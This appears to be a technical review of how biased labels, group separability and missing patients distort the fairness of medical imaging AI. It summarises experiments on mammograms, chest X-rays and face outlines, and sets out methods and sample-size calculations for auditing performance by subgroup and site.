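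X-rays reveal whether a patient is over 60 with an AUROC of about 0.93, yet a chest X-ray model didn't need older patients in its final training data. Both findings can hold because Alloula and colleagues measured how far apart the groups were in the representation of a model trained to detect disease, and such a model can discard information about age that doesn't help with that task. When labels are biased by age, that information helps to predict the label, so training favours keeping it. A model that can separate the groups can learn one group's label errors separately. Alloula and colleagues found broadly this when they mislabelled some of the ill patients in one group.

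Biased labels can also make a model's internal representations of different groups less alike. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw outlines on photographs of faces, after shrinking the training outlines for a varying share of the women. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the distance between the average representations of men and women rose from 7.5 to 19.0.

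Differences between hospitals may be especially easy for a model to learn. Alloula and colleagues found that attributes of the image, such as the view or source, generally separated patients more than demographic attributes did. If one hospital's labels are poor and its scanner leaves a recognisable trace in its images, a model can learn to underdiagnose that hospital's patients while performing normally elsewhere.

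### Why even the best possible model has gaps

Even perfect labels and unlimited data would not guarantee equal performance across groups. Pfohl and colleagues study an ideal predictor, which gives each patient the true probability of disease given the available information. They consider several ways groups can differ, such as in their images, how common the disease is and how it presents, and find that ideal prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of these cases.

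Suppose 80% of patients with a clear shadow are ill, as are 30% of those with a faint shadow and none of those without a shadow. These risks are the same at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each, but the second has more patients with early disease.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clear shadow | 100 (80 ill) | 50 (40 ill) |
| Patients with a faint shadow | 100 (30 ill) | 200 (60 ill) |
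| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | 73% | 40% |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity at a threshold of 0.2 | 90% | 83% |

The model scores every patient correctly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it misses a far larger share of ill patients at the second hospital than at the first. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 removes the gap in sensitivity but leaves a gap in specificity. No change to the model would remove both gaps without giving some patients a less accurate score. The second hospital needs a test that can distinguish early disease from harmless shadows.

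Sensitivity and specificity are equal across groups in one of the cases that Pfohl and colleagues study, where the groups differ only in how common the disease is and the model has no information about group. An ideal model that knows the group will use it, because the same shadow is more likely to mean disease in a group where the disease is common, and sensitivity and specificity will then differ between groups. Withholding the group from the model may change little if the image reveals it. When the image fully identifies the group, the ideal model behaves the same whether or not it is also given the group as an input.

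The ideal model that uses each patient's group is well calibrated in every group, so poor calibration in any group means a model can be improved. Good calibration in every group doesn't prove that a model is ideal, because a model that gave every patient their group's average risk would be well calibrated but couldn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones in the same group. Reweighting one group to resemble another can help explain a gap between them, but a badly fitted model can pass that test too.

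### When patients are missing from the data

All of this assumes that the patients in the dataset represent those on whom clinicians will use the model. Pfohl and colleagues show that the harm from missing patients depends on why they are missing. If the reason depends only on the image and the patient's group, an ideal model given the group as an input still produces correct risks, because the dataset has the right proportion of ill people among patients with the same image and group. But the measured gap may differ from the real one because the mix of easy and difficult cases has changed.

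The outcome is worse if both disease and group affect which patients are missing. In one of their simulations, the dataset keeps 80% of healthy patients in both groups, but only 50% of ill patients in the first group and 25% in the second. If each group has 200 patients whose images imply a true risk of 50%, the dataset keeps 80 healthy and 50 ill patients from the first group, for an apparent risk of 38%, and 80 healthy and 25 ill patients from the second, for an apparent risk of 24%. An ideal model trained on these data would give the two sets of patients different scores, although their true risk is the same. With a threshold of 0.3, it would flag only those in the first group.

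Testing the model on other patients from the same dataset would appear to confirm both wrong figures, because those patients were selected in the same way. To discover the error, somebody would have to find out what happened to the missing patients. If selection had depended only on disease, the model would still understate the risk, but by the same amount for patients with the same score in either group.

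### How biased test labels distort a gap

In the earlier example of two clinics, errors in the test labels could hide a real performance gap or create the appearance of one. Petersen and colleagues conclude that equal performance on a test set is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal performance on patients.

Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". In their experiment with faces, they scored each predicted outline by its overlap with the outline in the dataset, which gave the measured gap between men and women, and by its overlap with the original, unshrunk outline, which gave the true gap. When half of the women had shrunken outlines, the measured gap was 11.4 percentage points and the true gap was 5.5. When three-quarters of them did, the measured gap fell to 10.0 while the true gap rose to 17.0, so anyone who saw only the measured gap would have thought the model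 had become slightly fairer.

The likely explanation is that at 50% the model still drew fairly accurate outlines for women and scored lower wherever the test outline was wrong. At 75% it had learned to draw shrunken outlines, which matched most of the test set. Enlarged outlines could also exaggerate a gap. In one case the measured gap was 8.28 points, while the true gap was 1.65. The paper argues that enlarging outlines overstates the gap and shrinking them understates it. However, in its figures, shrunken outlines sometimes overstate the gap and sometimes understate it, so knowing the type of error is not enough to correct the measurement.

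Parikh and colleagues also tried to detect label bias without any correct labels, by looking for places where a model's confident predictions differed from the dataset's labels. For women's faces, the estimated error rate rose from 3.1% to 15.0% when they shrank half of the outlines. The warning signs weakened when they shrank all of them, because the model had learned the error and its predictions no longer differed from the labels. On photographs of skin lesions with no added errors, the estimated rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. Annotators may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, or the edges of the lesions may have been harder for the model to find, and this method can't separate the two explanations.

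### The limit on removing group information

A model that can recognise a patient's group may learn that group's wrong labels. Fair representation learning tries to prevent this by training the model so that its representation contains no information about the group. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that when the training and test data have the same distribution, this either has no effect or does harm.

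The method has an effect only if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept. An ideal model keeps only information that helps predict the training labels, so the removed information must have helped predict them. The method does no harm only if the remaining information predicts the test labels as well as the whole image does, so the removed information must add nothing to that prediction. Both conditions can't hold if the training and test data have the same distribution, so in that case the method either has no effect or does harm.

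The proof assumes that disease features and group features are separate parts of the image, and that ordinary training keeps exactly the information it needs. The second assumption can fail when a model has too little data, because the model may rely on group features that only seem to help by chance. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that removing group information could be useful in that case. They question how often this matters now that developers train large models on large datasets, but it may matter more where labels are scarce.

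"Harm" in this proof also means worse prediction of the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose clinicians underdiagnose rural patients in both the training and test data. A model that didn't reproduce this error would find more of the ill patients but score worse on the test. The proof therefore leaves open whether removing group information could help patients when the training labels are biased. A test set drawn at random from the same dataset would be a poor way to detect any such benefit, because its labels share the bias.

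### What the data cannot settle

Researchers can check some of these assumptions by measuring separability and estimating how far apart two groups lie in a model's representation, although Alloula and colleagues warn that small samples make this distance look too large. They cannot tell from the recorded labels alone whether those labels match the patients' true conditions, or whether missing patients resemble those in the dataset. Whether a model should use a real difference between groups is partly an ethical question, so data alone cannot settle it.

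The examples in *No Fair Lunch* come in pairs because the data alone can't distinguish the artefact from the real difference. Suppose a dataset labels 60% of city patients with a faint lung shadow as ill, but only 30% of rural patients with the same shadow. Rural clinicians may be missing half of the disease, or faint shadows in the countryside may more often be harmless scars from old infections. In the second case, the labels are right and the model should take the patient's location into account. Both explanations fit the dataset equally well, and more records of the same kind would not show which is correct. Biopsies or careful follow-up of a random sample of these patients in both places could show this.

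## Experiments that corrupt or remove the labels of one group

Researchers who can't tell which labels in a dataset are wrong can still study how wrong labels affect a model. They take labels that seem reliable, deliberately corrupt some of those belonging to one group, and train a model on the altered data. They can then use the original labels to compare its performance with that of a model trained on the unaltered data.

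### Mammograms from three scanner makers

Stanley and colleagues did this with EMBED, a collection of mammograms from four hospitals. Radiologists grade breast density from A (mostly fatty) to D (mostly dense), and the model had to distinguish grades A and B from C and D. Sensitivity here is the share of dense images that the model classifies as dense. The experiment used 192,090 images, half of them dense. Hologic scanners produced 89% of the images, GE scanners 8.3% and Fujifilm scanners 2.7%.

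In each run, the researchers relabelled as non-dense 30% of the density C patients from one scanner maker. They did not relabel category D because a radiologist is more likely to confuse C with its neighbour B. They trained the model on 60% of the data, used 20% as a tuning set and tested it on the remaining 20% with the original labels. The operating threshold was the score at which the model flagged 10% of the tuning images labelled non-dense. They set it once with correct tuning labels and once with tuning labels that had the same errors as the training data.

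| Maker with wrong labels | Tuning labels | Sensitivity, Fujifilm | Sensitivity, GE | Sensitivity, Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 92.3% | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| Fujifilm | Correct | 75.0% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Fujifilm | Biased | 72.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| GE | Correct | 94.1% | 78.0% | 91.4% |
| GE | Biased | 93.1% | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| Hologic | Correct | 93.8% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| Hologic | Biased | 84.4% | 82.8% | 51.8% |

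Errors in a small group's labels mainly harmed that group. A model can identify the scanner maker perfectly from the image (AUROC 1.00), so it can learn to give lower scores to dense images from one maker only. When the Fujifilm labels were wrong, the false positive rate on Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%. This suggests that the scores of all Fujifilm images had dropped, and that the model could still separate dense from non-dense images fairly well. A lower threshold for Fujifilm alone might restore much of the lost sensitivity, but the experiment didn't test this.

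Stanley and colleagues also divided the images at random into three equal groups, which no model can distinguish, and corrupted the labels of one. Sensitivity stayed at about 91% in all three groups with correct tuning labels but fell to about 83% in all three with biased ones, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the drop.

### Why the threshold matters so much

When the Hologic images had the wrong labels, the same trained model had a sensitivity of 89.8% on them with one threshold and 51.8% with the other. The size of the drop follows from how the researchers set the threshold, and the numbers of images in EMBED are enough to reconstruct it.

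The dataset has about 96,000 truly non-dense images. Relabelling 30% of Hologic's category C as non-dense adds about 23,000 mislabelled dense images, if the relabelled patients have a typical number of images each. About 193 of every 1,000 images labelled non-dense are then actually dense.

A threshold set on correct labels flags about 90% of the dense images and 10% of the others. Among these 1,000 images, it would flag about 173 of the 193 dense images and 81 of the 807 non-dense ones. Under the biased labels, all 254 are false positives, so the false positive rate appears to be 25% when it is really 10%.

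To get back to 10%, the developer has to raise the threshold until the model flags only 100 of the 1,000 images. The truly non-dense images drop out first because they have lower scores. But even if all of them drop out, the model can flag at most 100 of the 193 dense images, or 52%. The mislabelled dense images look the same as Hologic's correctly labelled images in category C, so the model will miss about half of those too. The measured sensitivity of 51.8% is very close to this limit. The true false positive rate for Hologic images fell to 1.2%, far below the 10% the developer intended.

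The same calculation explains why biased tuning labels made little difference when the errors were in the Fujifilm images. The mislabelled images would make up only 0.7% of those labelled non-dense, so the threshold would barely move. The harm to the Fujifilm group came from training, so checking the tuning labels would not have prevented it.

The damage also depends on how the developer chooses the threshold. If the developer had instead chosen the score that catches 90% of the images labelled dense, randomly relabelling some dense images as non-dense would hardly change the threshold, because the images still labelled dense would be a fairly representative sample of all dense images. However, the threshold could shift if clinicians labelled non-dense images as dense.

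### Eleven pairs of datasets and groups

Scanner makers are unusually easy to tell apart. Jones and colleagues tested groups that vary more in how easily they can be told apart, using five public datasets of skin images, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They studied eleven dataset-attribute pairs, such as MIMIC-CXR and sex. For each pair, they relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They then trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the original labels, and tested all of them against the original labels.

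In the five pairs with subgroup separability below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the loss tended to grow with separability and fell mostly on the group with the wrong labels. In one exception, wrong labels for women in MIMIC-CXR also significantly reduced accuracy for men. Jones and colleagues think the model had learned a separate rule for each sex, which left fewer cases for learning the rule for men.

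The theory of separability explains why even a model that recognises the group doesn't miss a quarter of its ill patients. Randomly relabelling a quarter of the group's ill patients as healthy reduces a patient's apparent risk from p to 0.75p. A model that flags patients above 50% will then miss those with a true risk between 50% and 67%, but it will still flag those at higher risk. If the image doesn't reveal the group, and the group makes up half of the patients, the apparent risk is 0.875p for everyone, and the model misses only patients with a true risk between 50% and 57%.

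These results don't establish 0.9 as a safe limit. All six pairs above it come from chest X-rays, and all five below it come from skin or retinal images, so the type of image or the size of the dataset could explain some of the difference. The mammography experiment is better evidence that separability matters, because it compared recognisable and random groups in the same set of images, although these groups also differed in size. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a small loss, especially in the smaller datasets.

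To check what the models had learned, Jones and colleagues also froze each trained network and retrained only its last layer to predict the patient's group. Among networks trained on corrupted labels, those with more separable groups retained more information about group. The relationship was not significant among networks trained on the original labels. This supports the theory that biased labels make group information useful to a model.

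### Finding wrong labels by confident disagreement

Parikh and colleagues adapted Confident Learning to look for label bias in image outlines without correct labels. They count how often a model confidently disagrees with the labels in each group.

They divide the dataset into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model can memorise the labels it is checking. For every pixel, the model estimates the probability that it lies inside the object. A pixel counts as a suspected error if the model predicts the opposite of its label with a probability above a cut-off. The cut-off for "inside" is the average probability of "inside" among all pixels with that label, and the cut-off for "outside" is calculated in the same way. In one of their models, these cut-offs were 0.90 and 0.96.

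The label error rate of an image is then:

label error rate = suspected errors / pixels inside either the labelled or the predicted outline

Dividing by this area prevents a large background from hiding the errors. The group's rate is the average of its images' rates. The direction of the errors is a similar fraction that counts suspected errors inside the labelled outline as positive and those outside it as negative. Suppose a clinician's outline covers 800 pixels, and the model predicts a larger one that contains all of these plus 200 more. If the model is confident about 150 of the extra pixels, the label error rate is 150/1,000, or 15%, and the direction is −15%. The negative sign means the clinician may have drawn the outline too small.

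Parikh and colleagues tested this on the 30,000 face photographs in which they had shrunk some of the women's outlines. The estimated error rate for women tripled to 9.3% when only a quarter of their outlines were shrunk. The rate for men, whose outlines were unchanged, stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. The direction for women was −6.1% when half of their outlines were shrunk, and positive when the researchers enlarged outlines instead. Making the model artificially overconfident or underconfident hardly changed the results, because the cut-offs moved with the model's confidence.

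When the researchers shrank every woman's outline, the models learned the error and the direction weakened to −2.9%. The models' predictions disagreed with the correct outlines by 18.4% for women and 2.2% for men, which exposed the problem. But a hospital can make this comparison only if experts have produced some correct outlines.

It also failed when careless labelling affected both groups to different degrees. Simulated annotators altered 85% of the women's outlines and 65% of the men's, and larger alterations were more common among the women's. The model's true performance was 8.9 percentage points worse for women, but the gap measured with the dataset's own labels was only 0.7 points. The estimated label error rates were almost identical in the two groups. This may be the most worrying failure, because in real hospitals the same group of careful and careless readers often labels all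 patients, and some patients are more likely to get a careless reader.

Estimated error rates can also give false alarms. Parikh and colleagues tinted some microscope images of cells without changing how the cells were outlined. The estimated error rate was 10.2% for tinted images and 7.6% for the others. A difference between groups is therefore a reason for experts to re-read a sample of images from both, but it isn't enough to conclude that one group has worse labels.

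Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, used influence functions to find wrong labels. An influence function estimates how a model's error on one case would change if a particular training case had slightly more weight. A training case that makes many mistakes worse may have a wrong label. The researchers tested this on handwritten fours and nines after relabelling 20% of the nines as fours. At one cut-off, the method found almost 90% of the wrong labels and flagged 0.4% of the correct ones.

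The result was less clear for CheXpert, where the researchers changed the label to negative on 20% of the X-rays that showed fluid around the lung. Mislabelled X-rays tended to have higher influence scores, but chest X-rays are much harder to classify than digits, and the researchers had to simplify the calculation by using only the network's last layer. The method also starts from test cases that the model got wrong, so it needs correct labels for those cases. The planted errors affected one diagnosis, not one group of patients, so the experiment doesn't show that influence scores can reveal a difference in label quality between groups.

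### Changing a group's share of the training data

Other experiments leave the labels unchanged but vary how many come from each group. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect 14 chest conditions using datasets with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% women. They kept the number of images the same and gave men and women equal numbers of cases of each condition.

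Averaged over all conditions, models did significantly worse for a sex that supplied only 25% of the training images than models trained on equal numbers of both sexes. Models trained on equal numbers did about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone. Women were therefore not measurably harmed when men's images replaced half of an all-female training set, but they were when men's images replaced three-quarters of it. The result held for three network designs and two datasets, and it led to the common recommendation to use balanced data.

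Later work has shown that balancing the sexes in the training data matters much less in some cases. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with only one image per patient, because some patients had more than 100 images and could dominate the results. In detecting a collapsed lung, models did better for men on the ChestX-ray14 images from Maryland, whatever the share of women in training, but better for women on CheXpert.

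Biology alone can't easily explain a gap that reverses between two American hospitals. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of the images to remove the breasts, and the gap remained. They also trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other. For collapsed lung, the gap was large only in tests on the Maryland images, wherever the training images came from. The cause seems to lie in the test images or their labels, so more training images of women would be unlikely to fix it.

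Wrong labels are one possible cause. If a report reads "no change from previous", the labelling software may record no finding even though the patient is still ill. Weng and colleagues found that performance improved when they chose an image with a positive label for every patient who had one, and inferred that many "no finding" labels are wrong. This is plausible, but their method also stops counting patients as healthy if they have a positive label on another image. The comparison group is then healthier, which would make the task easier even if all the labels were right.

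Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained models to recognise malignant skin lesions using seven different mixes of men and women. Their standard model did better for men when at least 75% of the training images were of men. But when 95% were of women, it did equally well for both sexes, even though only about 180 of the 3,500 images were of men.

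Raumanns and colleagues also varied the mix of patient ages in the training data. The model did best for patients aged 50 or under even when they made up only 5% of the data, perhaps because malignant lesions are easier to tell from harmless ones in younger people. These results are tentative because the researchers trained only five models for each mix and ran no significance tests, and the dataset with mostly older patients was half the size of the one with mostly younger patients.

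Alloula and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data from 0 to 100% in eleven steps. Most of their experiments retrained only the last layer of a network that had already learned from all the groups, so even at a share of 0% the network had previously seen data from that group. When they trained networks from scratch, groups that looked more different to the model were still more sensitive to their share, but the effects were up to ten times as large. A developer who adapts an existing model may therefore need fewer local labels than one who trains a model from scratch, provided the original training data included similar patients.

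All of these experiments replaced one group's images with another's, whereas a hospital that labels more of its own cases usually adds them to its existing data. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested adding data in intensive care, combining 1,000 patients from the hospital where the model would be tested with 1,000 from another source. The number of patients a source could supply from a particular group poorly predicted whether adding them would help that group. The source of the extra patients can matter more than the group they belong to.

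### What planted errors leave out

Experiments usually add label errors at random, whereas clinicians make more mistakes on difficult cases. If a researcher relabels a random 25% of ill patients as healthy, about three out of four labels remain correct for every kind of image, and a model can still learn that each kind indicates disease. If a clinic instead misses the faintest 25% of cases, the overall error rate is the same, but every label for a faint case is wrong, and a model that recognises the clinic's images will learn that faint shadows in them are harmless. Stanley and colleagues came closer to this pattern by corrupting labels only in category C, but they still chose patients at random within it. Real errors could therefore do more harm than these experiments suggest, even at the same rate.

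The experiments also treat the original labels as correct. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may already underdiagnose some groups, but expect this to matter less than the errors they added. This is uncertain for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, because the two radiologists who re-read images for Rafferty and Rajan rejected about half of the labels they checked. Those errors may affect all groups equally, which would add noise to the results without creating a false gap.

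In real data, poor labels and difficult images often occur together. In *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) studied MAMA-MIA, a set of breast MRI scans with tumour outlines drawn by software. The outlines were less accurate for younger patients, even after the researchers controlled for where the scans came from. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, which makes tumours harder for both software and radiologists to outline.

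*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), a follow-up on the same scans, found that training a new model on the software's outlines made the bias worse. Neither poor labels nor a larger number of difficult cases among younger patients fully explained the bias. Younger patients' tumours seem to differ in kind from those of older patients, so balancing the number of cases would not be enough. An experiment with planted errors can't reveal this difference, because the researcher chooses which labels are wrong without regard to how difficult the images are.

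Software-drawn labels can also share the errors of the model under test. In *False Confidence* (2026), an audit of neck MRI scans, experts drew some of the outlines, and a model trained on those drew the rest. A new model trained on the same expert outlines tended to make the same mistakes as the first model, so testing it against the first model's outlines overstated its performance by about 8 points on a 100-point overlap scale. It also made the scores within each group more alike, which can make a trivial difference between groups statistically significant. Measured against expert outlines, the new model showed no unfairness by sex, race or age.

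## How to analyse performance by subgroup and by site

A subgroup analysis compares a model's output with the reference standard separately for each group of patients and each site. The results are easy to misread because measured performance can differ by chance between small groups, and patients from different groups often go to different hospitals. An analyst has to decide what to compare before seeing the results, and needs enough patients with the disease in every group.

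Most published tests of commercial products don't report performance by subgroup. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that validated 252 radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 also gave the product's performance in each group, and only eight did so for race. The odds that a study reported performance by group rose by about 4% a year, but this could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. One author searched for and selected the studies, so the counts may be slightly off.

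### What an overall figure leaves open

A reader who has only a product's overall sensitivity can still work out the worst case for a group:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of ill patients

A model with an overall sensitivity of 84% misses 16 of every 100 ill patients. If 47 of those 100 patients are women, all 16 missed patients could be women. The model would then find every ill man but only 31 of the 47 ill women (66%).

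Walston and colleagues give this example for Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% in published studies. However, their 47% is the share of women among all patients. That share would be right for accuracy, which counts everyone, but sensitivity depends only on patients with the disease. If women made up only 30% of those patients, the sensitivity for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.30 = 47%, which would happen if every missed patient were a woman. A group that made up 14% of the patients with the disease could have a sensitivity of zero, because the 16% who are missed could include the whole group.

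These are limits rather than estimates. A product is very unlikely to find every ill man and make all its mistakes on women, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out.

### Choosing the groups

Researchers usually compare the groups that the law protects from discrimination. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% used demographic groups, 14% used clinical groups, such as patients with diabetes, and 5% used features of the health system, such as the scanner or hospital.

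They also interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care. The interviewees named 11 groups that might be at risk. One tool screens electrocardiograms for thickened heart muscle. A developer pointed out that a pattern suggesting this condition in someone of northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. Another tool predicts when a blood test will show no change, and a clinician worried about patients on dialysis, whose results fluctuate more. For a tool that predicts readmission to hospital, patients and clinicians named people with limited English, a group that none of the 73 studies had examined. The interviews don't show that the tools perform worse for any of these groups, but an analyst can use them to choose which subgroups to test.

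How a hospital takes an image can affect a model's performance more than the patient's demographic group does. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from Stanford. Its sensitivity was 48% for men and 46% for women, but 59% when the X-ray beam entered through the patient's back and 46% when it entered through the front, a direction that makes the heart look larger than it is.

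Where specialists are scarce, the analyst should also group patients by how they got their diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, a panel or a single general clinician. A performance gap between two sites is hard to interpret if one site's labels come from biopsies and the other's from hurried reports.

### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

Some risky attributes are hard for clinicians to guess because they concern cameras and file formats. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that looks for such attributes before anyone trains a diagnostic model. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), which reports the tool's publication in *npj Digital Medicine*, gives the example of skin images from two clinics that use different cameras.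 One clinic mostly treats patients at high risk of cancer and the other is a general practice, so a model could learn to recognise the camera instead of the cancer.

G-AUDIT calculates two quantities for each recorded attribute. The first is its utility, which measures how much the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label given attribute)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For example, two clinics might supply equal numbers of images, with cancer in half of the first clinic's images and 10% of the second's. Someone who doesn't know which clinic an image comes from has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis. Knowing the clinic reduces this to 0.73, so the utility is 0.15 before the tool's adjustment for chance and the number of categories.

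The second quantity is detectability, which is close to subgroup separability. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image and measure how much its predictions reveal about the true value. Where the disease itself changes the image, they train separate networks for ill and healthy patients, so that a network can't use signs of the disease to predict the attribute.

A shortcut requires both quantities to be high. Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, with these results:

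| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions are probably proxies for the camera and the clinic. Networks could predict the original dimensions even after the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions.

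To estimate the possible harm, the team added an artificial marker to the images and varied how often it agreed with the label. They then tested the trained models on images where the marker always indicated the wrong diagnosis. For a marker with the same utility as the year or image size, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. Real cameras would rarely mislead a model so consistently, so this drop is closer to an upper limit than to the loss expected in practice.

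The score of zero for skin colour means that cancer was about as common at every recorded skin colour. That could be true even if the dataset had only 20 images of dark skin, so the score doesn't show that a model will work equally well on dark skin. G-AUDIT checks for shortcuts, so it won't reveal that a group has too few cases. Someone who knows the disease also has to judge the results, because older people do get more skin cancer, and a model may be right to use signs of age.

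The tool also can't distinguish a clinic that misses many cancers from one where fewer patients have cancer, so experts still have to re-read some images, perhaps starting with those where a model's high-confidence prediction differs from the label.

### Patients whose group nobody recorded

G-AUDIT can only examine recorded attributes, and Drenkow and colleagues left out images with any missing values. Missing information is common. According to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 4% of FDA-approved AI devices have published information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% report on age groups.

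Leaving out patients whose group is unknown can create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 ill patients with lighter skin (90%) and 40 of 50 with darker skin (80%). It also finds 35 of another 50 ill patients whose skin tone nobody recorded. If the 15 it missed all have darker skin and the 35 it found all have lighter skin, the true rates are 93% for lighter skin and 62% for darker skin. If it's the other way round, they are 78% and 88%, and the gap is reversed. Both extremes are unlikely, but reporting them shows how far the conclusion depends on the missing records.

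Walston and colleagues recommend listing unknown values as their own category. They also suggest testing the product on a second, public dataset that does record the groups. This could reveal a weakness, but it can't show how the product performs on local patients with local equipment. Another option is to use software to cluster similar images, which requires no demographic records.

### Fixing the measure and the threshold

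The analyst should write down the groups, the measures and the operating threshold before looking at the results. In *meval*, a paper on a free software toolbox for subgroup analysis, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing which ones differ.

Measures that depend on how common the disease is, such as accuracy, can mislead. In Bissoto and colleagues' study, the model found 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and only 43% in white patients, yet its accuracy was lower for Black patients (83% against 87%). This was partly because Black patients had more false alarms. More of their X-rays also showed an enlarged heart (about 21% against 14%, judging from the published figures), which lowered accuracy because the model was much worse at recognising enlarged hearts than normal ones.

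Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of ill and healthy patients, so if it doesn't lie between them, at least one of the figures is wrong. For X-rays that also show fluid in the lungs, the same study reports an accuracy of 80%, a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 10%. The 10% is probably the false positive rate, which would make the specificity 90%.

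Sensitivity and the false positive rate also need to be reported together. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, each with a single threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of the positive images in the tuning data. Among patients under 40 at the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-CXR, the models typically raised a false alarm on 13% of negative X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from white patients. They typically detected disease in 50% of positive X-rays from Hispanic patients and 70% of those from white patients. Both rates were lower for Hispanic patients because their scores were lower overall, so fewer of their X-rays reached the shared threshold. Reporting only false alarms would make the models appear to favour Hispanic patients, while reporting only missed disease would make them appear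 to favour white patients.

If two groups have the same AUROC but different error rates, Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold before retraining the model. But different error rates don't prove that the groups need different thresholds, because even an ideal model can have different error rates across groups. If one group has a lower AUROC, changing the threshold won't help the model distinguish that group's ill patients from its healthy ones.

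### Counts, intervals and sample sizes

In the earlier example of two clinics, the model found 90 of 100 ill patients in one and 70 of 100 in the other. How sure can the clinics be that this gap isn't chance? Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses the Wilson interval for measures of this kind:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured sensitivity, n is the number of ill patients, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 83% to 94% for the first clinic and 60% to 78% for the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If each clinic had only 20 ill patients, and the model found 18 in the first and 14 in the second, the intervals would be 70% to 97% and 48% to 85%. The gap would still be 20 points, but chance could easily have produced it.

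Simple formulas for confidence intervals fail in small groups. If a model finds all ten ill patients in a group, the usual "plus or minus" formula gives a sensitivity of 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. A good method produces 95% intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time and are no wider than necessary. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compares methods on both criteria.

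A clinic can use similar formulas to plan a test. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, it needs about

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139 ill patients per group.

If 10% of patients have the disease, each group needs about 1,400 patients. By this standard, Walston and colleagues found that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis products had too few men or too few women. One dataset had 5,887 people, but fewer than 20 of them (0.3%) had tuberculosis.

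Comparing two groups takes many more. With 139 ill patients in each, a test would detect a real fall from 90% to 85% only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680 ill patients.

At a prevalence of 10%, this is 6,800 patients per group, or 13,600 for two groups. If a panel needs up to nine one-minute readings per patient, labelling them all could take about 2,040 hours, roughly a year's full-time work for one radiologist. An audit can reduce this work by sampling more of the patients who are likely to be ill. Large gaps are much easier to find. About 59 ill patients per clinic would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70%, so a small hospital can still discover a serious failure.

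These calculations count patients, not images. Four X-rays of the same person provide less information than X-rays of four people, because a model that misreads one X-ray of a person will often misread the others. Lotfinia and colleagues tested how much this matters by shuffling the recorded race among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. When a test counted images, it falsely found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% when a test resampled whole patients.

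### Checking calibration in each group

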